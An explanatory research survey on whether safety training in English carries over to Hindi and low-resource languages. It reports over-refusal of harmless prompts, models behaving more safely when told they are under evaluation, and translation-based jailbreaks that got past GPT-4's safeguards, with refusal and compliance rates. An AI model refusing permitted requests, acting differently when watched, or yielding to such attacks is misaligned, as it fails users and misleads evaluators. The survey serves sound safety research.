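# Whether safety and factuality training in English carries over to Hindi and low-resource languages

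## How language models learn rules and facts mainly in English

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and behave in ways they consider acceptable. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests, and factuality training, which teaches it to give true answers, keep to its sources and indicate when it does not have an answer. Developers do most of both in English, but people use the models in hundreds of languages. The safety and accuracy of a model's answers in Hindi therefore depend largely on training done in English. Researchers call the effect of training in one language on behaviour in another cross-lingual transfer.

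### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model processes documents, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, without anyone grading its answers. It learns grammar and facts as it gets better at prediction. The training text also includes other languages, roughly in proportion to their share of the web. English was the content language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

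The imbalance in training text is much larger for Hindi. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, compares two open collections of web text. FineWeb has over 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, has 11.17 billion Hindi words, a ratio of about 1,250 to 1.

Translation can fill some of the gap. The same team machine-translated English documents into all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution and released about 2.83 trillion tokens, 225 billion of them in Latin letters. This adds far more Hindi to a model's training data, but the translations contain only the facts in the English originals, so they leave out anything about India that was never written down in English. The team warns that translated and machine-generated text does not guarantee reliable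 facts or a fair picture of a culture.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, which papers often call supervised fine-tuning, trains it on examples of requests with good replies. Some of the requests are harmful, and the good reply to those is a refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of adding Hindi. The team had a large language model translate about 200,000 English examples, kept about half after quality checks, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on English and Hindi together. About 5% of the data was unsafe material. Language models often refuse to translate such material, so the team identified it with a guard model (a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) and sent it through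 Google's ordinary translation service. The Hindi examples of refusal were therefore translated from English by the service the team was trying to improve on.

Developers then train the model on human preferences. People, or a model used in their place, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Some methods first build a reward model, which scores replies in place of the human judge. If the reward model scores replies in some language inaccurately, the language model trained on those scores learns the wrong behavior in that language.

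In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) found such a case with an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1. They gave it a harmful question with a safe and an unsafe answer in English, Hindi and Bodo, a language of north-east India. The model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one). One question is weak evidence, but the scores for a wider set of safe and unsafe answers also overlapped heavily in Bodo, while in English and Hindi they were separated.

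Few developers disclose how much of this later training they do outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Of the 24 models that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages. Only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

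### Why anything should transfer

A language model has one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses many of the same ones for every language. When training on English examples of refusals changes these shared parameters, it also changes how the model handles Hindi, even though the examples contain no Hindi.

That would explain side effects, but not why a model refuses the right requests in Hindi. For that, the model must also represent the two languages in partly the same way. A model converts the words of a sentence into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation, and multilingual models tend to produce similar lists for sentences with the same meaning. A harmful request in Hindi will therefore trigger a refusal if training ties refusal to this shared representation, but not if training ties it to English wording.

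In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a guard model on this idea. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, computed each language's average representation inside XLM-R, an older multilingual model, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then trained the guard model on labelled examples in 13 languages from across the clusters, including Hindi and Tamil, and tested it on languages with no labelled examples in training, including Marathi and Sinhala. The larger version, with about half a billion parameters, did better than other guard models of its size. They report that languages with plenty of text or close relatives in the training set gain most from this kind of transfer, and distant languages with little text gain least.

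It is good evidence that the ability to recognise harm can transfer across languages. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because a classifier labels prompts but does not decline them, and because the non-English tests were machine translations.

How well training carries over to other languages also seems to depend on what it teaches. Yong and colleagues interpret the literature up to 2025 as showing that training a model to avoid toxic or biased language carries over well, but refusal training does not. They list the reason for this difference as an open problem.

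### How transfer can fail

A model might refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language, or give the right date for a battle in English and the wrong one in Hindi. Three faults could cause this, and each needs a different fix.

The model may understand the language poorly because it has seen too little text in it, or because its tokeniser splits words into fragments too small to carry much meaning. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports how a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored on MILU, a test of India-centred knowledge. The model got 65.6 in English, 53.1 in Hindi, and between 32.8 (Kannada) and 40.1 (Marathi) in seven other Indian languages. Pretraining it on a further 120 billion tokens, 45% of them in Indian languages, helped most where it had been weakest. Kannada rose to 47.2 and Tamil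 from 34.2 to 46.6, while Hindi slipped to 51.4.

A model that cannot understand a harmful request may fail to refuse it, but it may also fail to give usable help. A low compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with) in a very small language therefore does not prove that safety training has carried over to that language.

A model can also understand a request well enough to answer it but not treat it as harmful. Yong and colleagues cite work on Arabic in which models responded safely to harmful prompts in Arabic script but gave harmful answers when the Arabic was written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. The models had to understand the prompts to give those answers, so they failed at the step from understanding to refusal. Some harms are also specific to a region. In South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for a person of Asian descent whom the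 speaker sees as having adopted Western values. A model that learned about insults from English examples could translate the word correctly without recognizing that it is an insult.

With facts, there is a third possibility, which is that the model has learned the fact and can give it in English but cannot retrieve it when asked in Hindi. The closest evidence comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a particular fact inside a trained model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises findings that edits made only in English often do not carry over to low-resource languages. Facts learned in pretraining may carry over better than edited ones, since many of them probably appeared in the training data in more than one language.

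These faults are hard to tell apart from scores alone. A low MILU score in Tamil could mean that the model understands Tamil poorly or that it fails to retrieve facts it has learned. The Bodo reward scores could mean that the model understands Bodo poorly or that it fails to recognize harm. More Bodo text in training would improve comprehension, while examples of refusals in Bodo would help the model recognize harm, but only if it can already read Bodo reasonably well.

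### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or few tools for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Studies that need a more precise definition often use *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure plain text, and the number of datasets in two large catalogues to measure labelled data, meaning text to which people have added answers, translations or categories.

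| Class | Name | What exists | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Konkani, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
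| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

A language's class does not follow from its number of speakers. Bhojpuri has tens of millions of speakers but is in class 1. The counts behind the classes date from 2020, and Wikipedia pages are a rough guide to the text models are trained on today, but researchers still use the scheme. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), on fact-checking by language models, uses all six classes. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), an early safety study, groups them into low (0 to 2), middle (3) and high (4 and 5).

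Many authors use the term "low-resource" without any such scheme. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found little agreement about what it means. The most common criterion was a shortage of labelled data, at 39.8%. Other criteria were a lack of speakers or linguists, missing software, poverty and political neglect, and communities having no say in what engineers build for them. Seven of the twenty languages studied most often in these papers were Indian.

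Researchers have classed Hindi as both high-resource and low-resource. It is the third most spoken language in the world, with 609.5 million speakers according to an Ethnologue figure quoted in *HindiLLM* (2024). Joshi and colleagues place it in their top two classes, and the 2023 safety study accordingly treats it as high-resource. Bansal and Mishra do the same, though their high-resource list also includes Swahili, a class 2 language. Paul and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, call Hindi "widely spoken yet low-resource", but fifteen months later a joint paper from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat listed it among twelve high-resource Indian languages. *IndicParam* (2025), a test for the smaller languages, describes Hindi as a major language. It classes Marathi, Gujarati, Nepali and Odia as low-resource and seven other languages as extremely low-resource.

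Each label makes sense depending on which language Hindi is compared with. Hindi has less than a thousandth as much text as English in the collections above, but far more than Bodo. Its MILU scores are also well below those for English and well above those for the other Indian languages. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore not hold for Hindi, and a good result in Hindi doesn't mean that results in Bodo will be good.

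### How much of the research is about English

Safety research concentrates on English as heavily as the training does. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and dropped the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models. Of the 2024 papers, 118 dealt only with English and 35 did not, compared with 6 and 1 in 2020. Yong and colleagues stress that this gap has widened. It grew from 5 papers to 83, but the share of English-only papers hardly changed and was about three-quarters in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

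Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Most other languages appeared as one entry in a large multilingual comparison and seldom had their own study. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, though all the remaining papers did, so readers can easily mistake those English results for general ones. The imbalance may be even larger across the field, since the authors chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences.

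In August 2026, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues published *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records in three databases. A language model did part of the screening. They excluded studies that covered only English, so their count cannot show how much English dominates the research. Most of the 50 studies attribute failures of transfer to uneven language coverage in pretraining. Translation is still the main way of creating safety tests, and African languages have fewer tests than the languages of other regions. The reviewers acknowledge that they included only publications written in English, an odd limitation for a review of low-resource languages.

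### What each kind of evidence can answer

Testers can give a finished model the same harmful request in several languages to see whether a safety gap exists and how big it is. These tests rarely show why, because the tester seldom knows which languages the developer used in safety training. Developers and government institutes can also test large commercial models, sometimes before release. To find the cause of a gap, researchers train a model in English alone and compare its behaviour in other languages before and after. They can also fine-tune a model to weaken its safety in one language and check whether the damage spreads to others.

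Measurements inside a model, including of its refusal signal, can help show whether it misunderstood a prompt or understood it but failed to recognize the harm. To study factuality, researchers count false statements in answers in different languages. They also ask for the same fact in two languages to find out whether a model has stored it but cannot retrieve it in one of them. Tests in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, and in Hindi written in Latin letters show whether results from clean Devanagari prompts hold for the way many people type. Translators and automatic graders also make mistakes, so researchers need to check the tests themselves to tell whether a measured gap comes from the model.

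## Tests that ask the same harmful question in several languages

Researchers look for a safety gap in a finished model by translating a list of harmful requests, usually from English. They send every version to the model with the same settings and compare how often it refuses in each language. Most researchers use each language's own script, not Hinglish or Hindi in Latin letters.

The better studies count refusals and harmful answers separately, because a model that fails to refuse may also fail to give usable help. They also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful ones alone. Researchers call refusing a harmless request over-refusal.

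### The 2023 studies and what followed

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, researchers at Brown University used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. The June 2023 version of the model complied with 1.0% of the instructions in English, 6.5% in Hindi, 13.3% in Bengali and 53.1% in Zulu. In Hmong it refused only 4.6%, but two-thirds of its answers were unclear, often just naming the language or translating the request into English.

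The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the combined share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four low-resource languages. The same measure for four high-resource languages, including Hindi, is 11%. In their 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues compare the 79% with "below 15%" for high-resource languages, but the 15% is an upper limit for each language taken separately.

In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 315 prompts that native speakers had translated into nine languages, not including Hindi. The same version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the prompts in English and to an average of 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The Bengali rate was 12.7%, close to the 13.3% that the Brown team found with machine translation. The two studies used different prompts,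 but the similar rates suggest that poor machine translation did not cause the gap between English and Bengali.

Results for newer models are less uniform. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translation alone no longer reliably gets past the safeguards of models such as GPT-4o mini, though the measured rates depended on whether people or software did the translating. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plainly worded harmful requests in English and Korean. Five closed commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6 points more often in Korean.

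Korean has far more text than most languages. In Somali, which has very little, small models still refuse far fewer harmful prompts than in English. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English, but 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 prompts in English and 7 in Somali.

### Agreement across twelve Indian languages

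Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe* (2026) is the largest test of this kind for India. They wrote 500 prompts in English on sensitive topics in South Asia, including caste, religion, gender, health and politics. Native speakers translated each prompt into 12 languages, for a total of 6,000. A quarter of the prompts are harmless. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28.

Ten models answered every prompt. They ranged from two older 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen1.5 and Mistral 7B, to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and included commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. GPT-4o, acting as the LLM judge, graded the 60,000 answers and labelled 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous.

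Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's main result is that agreement across languages was only 12.8%. They count a prompt as agreeing only if all 12 translations, put to the same model, get the same one of four labels, so one differing language is enough for disagreement. They conclude that the same prompt gets a different safety judgement in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes, but this doesn't mean that switching from Hindi to Tamil would change the judgement nine times out of ten.

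A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the answer in each language gets the majority label 85% of the time, and that the languages vary independently of one another. The chance that all 12 get it is then

0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

or about 14%, which is close to the reported figure. Under the same assumption, any two of the languages would get the same label at least 72% of the time (0.85²).

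Real disagreements are not independent. They probably cluster on borderline prompts, which makes unanimity more common for a given average match, so the average match behind the 12.8% is likely somewhat below 85%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score that does not require unanimity. The scores range from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3, with a mean of 69%. They show far less inconsistency than "nearly 90%" suggests.

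Some of the disagreement between languages may also come from the labels. The judge's instructions define a safe answer as one that is correct, harmless or contains an appropriate refusal, and a refusal as a clear refusal to engage. If a model declines the same request in Hindi and in Tamil, the judge could label one answer safe and the other a refusal, and the prompt would count as a disagreement. Random labeling errors would also create disagreements. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages but the judge mislabeled one answer in twenty at random, only 54% of prompts would get the same label in every language. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

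The "unsafe" label also covers answers that are factually wrong. A model that gets a harmless health question wrong in Odia receives the same label as one that explains how to commit a crime. This probably inflates the unsafe rates of the weakest models. Qwen1.5 7B gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time and Mistral 7B 45.5%, compared with 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.0% for Grok-3.

Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers and fewer ambiguous ones than Odia, Kannada or Punjabi. Part of that difference may be because the test cut every answer off at 200 tokens. The same content often takes more tokens in Indian scripts than in English, and one Kannada example in the paper was labeled "ambiguous" because the answer was incomplete.

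Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% of the harmless prompts in Hindi, its highest rate in any language tested. Over-refusal was worst for Mistral 7B in Punjabi, at 61.6%, but the much newer Llama 4 also refused 23.2% of the harmless prompts in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini had the lowest rates.

### Adversarial wording and harms that depend on context

The kind of harmful request may also affect how well safety training carries over. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with 140 prompts worded to trick the model and 140 that describe harmful real-world situations, such as fraud or hate speech. They machine-translated all 280 into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. They used a larger Llama model to judge whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

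The table gives averages over three open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The last column is the remainder.

| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

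The models behaved almost the same in Hindi as in English. They refused slightly more often in Hindi and gave about a dozen more harmful answers out of 840. But in Gujarati and Kannada, harmful answers were more than four times as common as in English. Most of that increase came from Llama 3 8B, which gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in each language.

Shukla and colleagues' explanation for the pattern, distance from English, does not fit well. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi, while Kannada belongs to an unrelated family, yet their scores are almost the same. The amount of training text is a better guess, although Assamese, a smaller language than either, did better than both. The paper also contrasts these results with refusal rates above 80% in French, German and Spanish. Those rates come from another team's study, in which the English rate was 82.7%, so the contrast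 is weak evidence about Indian languages.

In the paper's own results, the share of answers that are neither refusals nor harmful, such as off-topic replies, is 56.0% in English, the same as in Gujarati and higher than in Hindi. These figures contradict the paper's claim that such answers become much more common outside English.

The study reports that harmful answers rose steeply in Indian languages for prompts with adversarial wording and less steeply for contextual harms. It attributes the difference to safety training's reliance on patterns in English sentences, which translation disrupts, while concepts such as violence or fraud survive translation better. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The study gives no separate rates for the two kinds of prompt, and it notes that the contextual prompts barely affected either measure and mostly drew made-up or irrelevant answers. If those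 prompts rarely produced harmful answers in any language, a smaller increase would be expected whether or not the explanation is correct.

Other studies suggest that adversarial wording can be less effective after translation. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, gave two small open models the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Qwen2.5 7B refused 18.9% of the adversarially worded prompts in English but 58.9% in Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B refused 28.9% in English and 32.2% in Hindi, a difference that could be due to chance. But both models refused plainly worded harmful requests less often in Hindi than in English, with refusals falling from 94% to 84% for Llama and from 91% to 82% for Qwen.

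Lee and colleagues saw something similar in Korean. With adversarial prompts, the harm score (0 to 100) was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. When they removed the tricks and left only the request, the average difference in compliance was less than 1 point. They suggest that people had refined the prompts against models in English, so translation spoiled details the tricks depended on. A test that uses mostly adversarial prompts can therefore make a model look safer in Hindi than it is when someone asks directly.

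### Refusing too little and refusing too much

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of Hindi with other Indian languages, because it uses both harmful and harmless prompts and somewhat larger models. Each model answered 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages. One of the models, Sarvam-M, was made by an Indian company and built on a model from the French company Mistral.

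| Model | Harmful refused: English | Hindi | Kannada | Harmless refused: English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 65.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 77.9% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

In Hindi the models refused 78.9% of harmful prompts on average, about the same as the 77.8% they refused in English. But they also refused 4.3% of harmless prompts in Hindi, more than twice the 1.6% they refused in English.

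The Kannada results show why tests need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Gemma refused more of both in Kannada, so its high score on harmful prompts partly reflects general caution. The two Qwen models refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones, so they were worse at telling them apart. A stricter refusal policy would not fix that, because it would also block more harmless prompts. Both Qwen models also refused fewer harmful prompts in Tamil and Telugu.

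Over-refusal also depends on what people ask. Al Sahili and colleagues used harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Qwen2.5 7B refused 6.4% of them in English and 19.8% in Hindi. *HealMed* (2026) used ordinary medical questions in nine languages and found that newer commercial models almost never refused. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Finding no gap between languages means little when the sample is small. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, five open models refused 100% of harmful prompts in a multilingual safety test, but each model was given only five prompts. A model that refuses 55% of such prompts would still refuse all five about one time in twenty. The ministry's team describes the numbers as indicative and recommends at least 50 samples per task.

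### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

The Brown researchers acknowledged in 2023 that they could show how translation got past GPT-4's safeguards but not why, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned the languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that a low refusal rate in a language could result from too little pretraining text or too little safety training in that language.

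Translation is another possible cause, because a harmful request can become vague or harmless when translated into Hindi. Al Sahili and colleagues used a separate model to label the prompts, and 6.2% of those it labeled harmful in English were labeled harmless in Hindi. This figure may include labeling errors as well as translation errors, since the model's labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts. But it is large enough to matter when the gap under study is about 10 points.

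Al Sahili and colleagues also gave their two models maths problems in the same languages, and both did worse in Hindi than in English. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 44% to 31% correct and Qwen2.5 7B from 74% to 62%. Weak language skills could therefore explain some of the lost refusals, but they do not seem to explain all of them. Llama's maths score fell most in Arabic, to 24%, but its refusals of plainly worded harmful requests fell by only 9 points there. In Turkish its maths score was higher, at 28%, yet its refusals fell by 20 points.

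To narrow down the cause further, Garg and colleagues repeated every prompt with a note, in the same language, stating that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. In Kannada, Qwen3 32B's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 63.8% to 88.9%, close to its English rate with the same note, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.5% to 11.0%. The note changed neither the translations nor the model's knowledge of Kannada, so the model must have been able to recognise many of the harmful requests it had failed to refuse.

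Across all four models, the note raised refusals of harmful prompts by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. A model that recognizes a safety test on its own may also refuse more often, and its score would then overstate how often it refuses in everyday use, perhaps by more in Kannada than in English.

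## Results from developers and government institutes

Government institutes and developers can test models in ways that most academic teams cannot. Institutes in several countries can have native speakers grade the answers. Developers can test a model before release, with and without the instructions they add in their consumer apps. Published results from institutes and developers show smaller gaps between languages than many academic tests do, although some scores are averages that could hide a larger gap.

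### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint testing exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All belong to an international network of AI safety institutes. They had run the tests by February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in full.

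The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They did not test Hindi, so Telugu was the only Indian language. Vij and colleagues say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma, but the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion.

The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions, which the institutes call jailbreaking. A further 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Some of the prompts were harmless. People and software translated all the prompts from English, and native speakers checked the translations.

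A third language model graded the answers, and then people at the participating institutes graded them again. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. When the two grades differed, the institutes used the human one.

On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. For both models, every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

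An overall difference of 10 to 15% leaves room for a much larger one in a single category. Japan's team found that jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. These prompts make up 36% of the full set. If every prompt counts equally, that difference alone would lower the overall Japanese score by

0.36 × (63.7 − 26.3) ≈ 13 points

which is within the reported range. Attacks on this model were more than twice as likely to work in Japanese, yet its overall score could still look close to the English one. The other model had a smaller gap, with success rates of 33% and 23%.

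The average gap between French and English was only about 1% because larger differences cancelled out. Both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information. The institutes did not use the jailbreaking prompts in Cantonese or Farsi because they had translated only part of the set. The good results in those two languages therefore exclude the category with the worst results in most other languages.

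Many answers were also in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Japan's team found that one model answered 62% of 400 Japanese prompts in English. These tests show whether a model recognises a harmful request in Japanese or Cantonese, but they are weaker evidence about how safely it writes in those languages.

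### Telugu and Kiswahili

In both Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. Vij and colleagues found the same pattern in Cantonese, Malay and Mandarin, and they also give examples in English and French. In one English example, the model warned that tracing a person's home address without consent could be illegal and then outlined how to do it. The fault therefore also occurs in languages with plenty of text, so improving the models' Telugu would probably not be enough to fix it.

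Incoherent answers were more common in Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi. One Telugu prompt asked whether a named man living in Yokohama was a certain person's biological parent. The model replied with nearly meaningless Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and twice gave the birthplace of an American actress. The prompt came from a Japanese dataset and kept its Japanese names, which may have made it harder to understand.

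Answers like this are difficult to grade for safety. The model revealed nothing private about the man, but it also showed no sign of recognising a privacy problem. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that did not fit their categories. They recommend separate labels in future for gibberish, off-topic answers and mixed languages.

A model can pass a safety test by mistake, even in a language it handles well. One French prompt prohibited discussion of space travel, then gave the model a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing to decode. The model incorrectly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, so it did not break the rule.

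In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, compared with 11 points in their averages over all languages. At least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Kenya's reviewers describe answers that repeated the prompt, answered a different question or mixed Kiswahili with English. In some cases the model said it would not reveal a secret word and revealed it in the same answer. The models' English scores would therefore have been of little help in choosing between them for Kiswahili.

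### Disagreements between people and the LLM judge

The institutes also wanted to know whether an LLM judge could replace human graders. Their short summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025), describes the automated results as fairly similar across languages. But when people checked the answers, they found errors in the automated grades, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

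In the full results, people and the judge disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The disagreement rate was 5% or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. The amount of training text does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

Some of these disagreements matter more than others. France's team agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so most of the French disagreement must concern whether an answer counted as a refusal. In Farsi, the judge often missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer, and the models tended to explain first and decline later, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.

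Japan's team published enough detail to show how many harmful answers the judge missed. Among 400 Japanese answers from one model, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted. If the team had used the judge alone, it would have reported that about 10% and 3% of answers were unacceptable, instead of 20% and 8%.

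Across the exercise, disagreement arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful detail. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. If a judge misses more harm in one language than in another, automated grading can therefore hide a gap between them, which is also a risk for IndicSafe.

The human grades also have weaknesses. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi had one. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Graders could see the judge's verdict before giving theirs, so they may have agreed with it more often than independent graders would have. For the main results, the institutes ran each language's tests only once, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar totals.

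### Anthropic's results for Hindi

Few developers publish safety results for separate languages. Anthropic did so in February 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that reports the developer's tests of the model. For this card, Anthropic added Hindi to the six languages it already tested: English, Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests to which the model gave a harmless response. This is the reverse of the compliance rate, so higher is safer. Anthropic also used harmless requests on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal. The table gives the English and Hindi results for four models, whose sizes Anthropic does not disclose.

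| Model | Harmless response to harmful request: English | Hindi | Refused harmless request: English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.78% | 0.37% | 1.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.83% | 0.22% | 1.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 97.92% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.39% | 0.04% | 0.26% |

Anthropic describes the two Opus models as near-perfect on harmful requests, with "minimal differences between languages". Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in English than in any other language. These differences are much smaller than the gaps that academic tests have found in small open models.

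All four models refused harmless requests more often in Hindi than in English, so the Opus models' slightly better results on harmful requests in Hindi may come partly from general caution. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse on both measures in Hindi, so they were a little less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi than in English. Anthropic interprets these results as a slightly different balance of caution between languages. Garg and colleagues also found that open models refused harmless requests more often in Hindi, but at much higher rates.

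These results also come from an easy test. Anthropic considered it nearly saturated, meaning recent models score so close to 100% that it no longer reveals much about them. The company therefore wrote a harder test, with harmful requests that were less explicit and harmless requests that came with long justifications, but ran it only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the harmless English prompts in the easy test and 8.50% in the hard one. It could have a problem of that size in Hindi that the table doesn't show.

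### What a pooled score can hide

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting one combined figure for all seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% through the API, the interface for software developers. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer app. The main difference is that only the claude.ai test used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Neither test included the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released models.

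A language with a much lower score can disappear in an average of seven. Suppose that the model scored 96.34% in six languages, which was the overall API rate of the earlier Claude Opus 5, and only 84.65% in Hindi. With equal numbers of prompts in each language, the average would be

(6 × 96.34 + 84.65) / 7 ≈ 94.67

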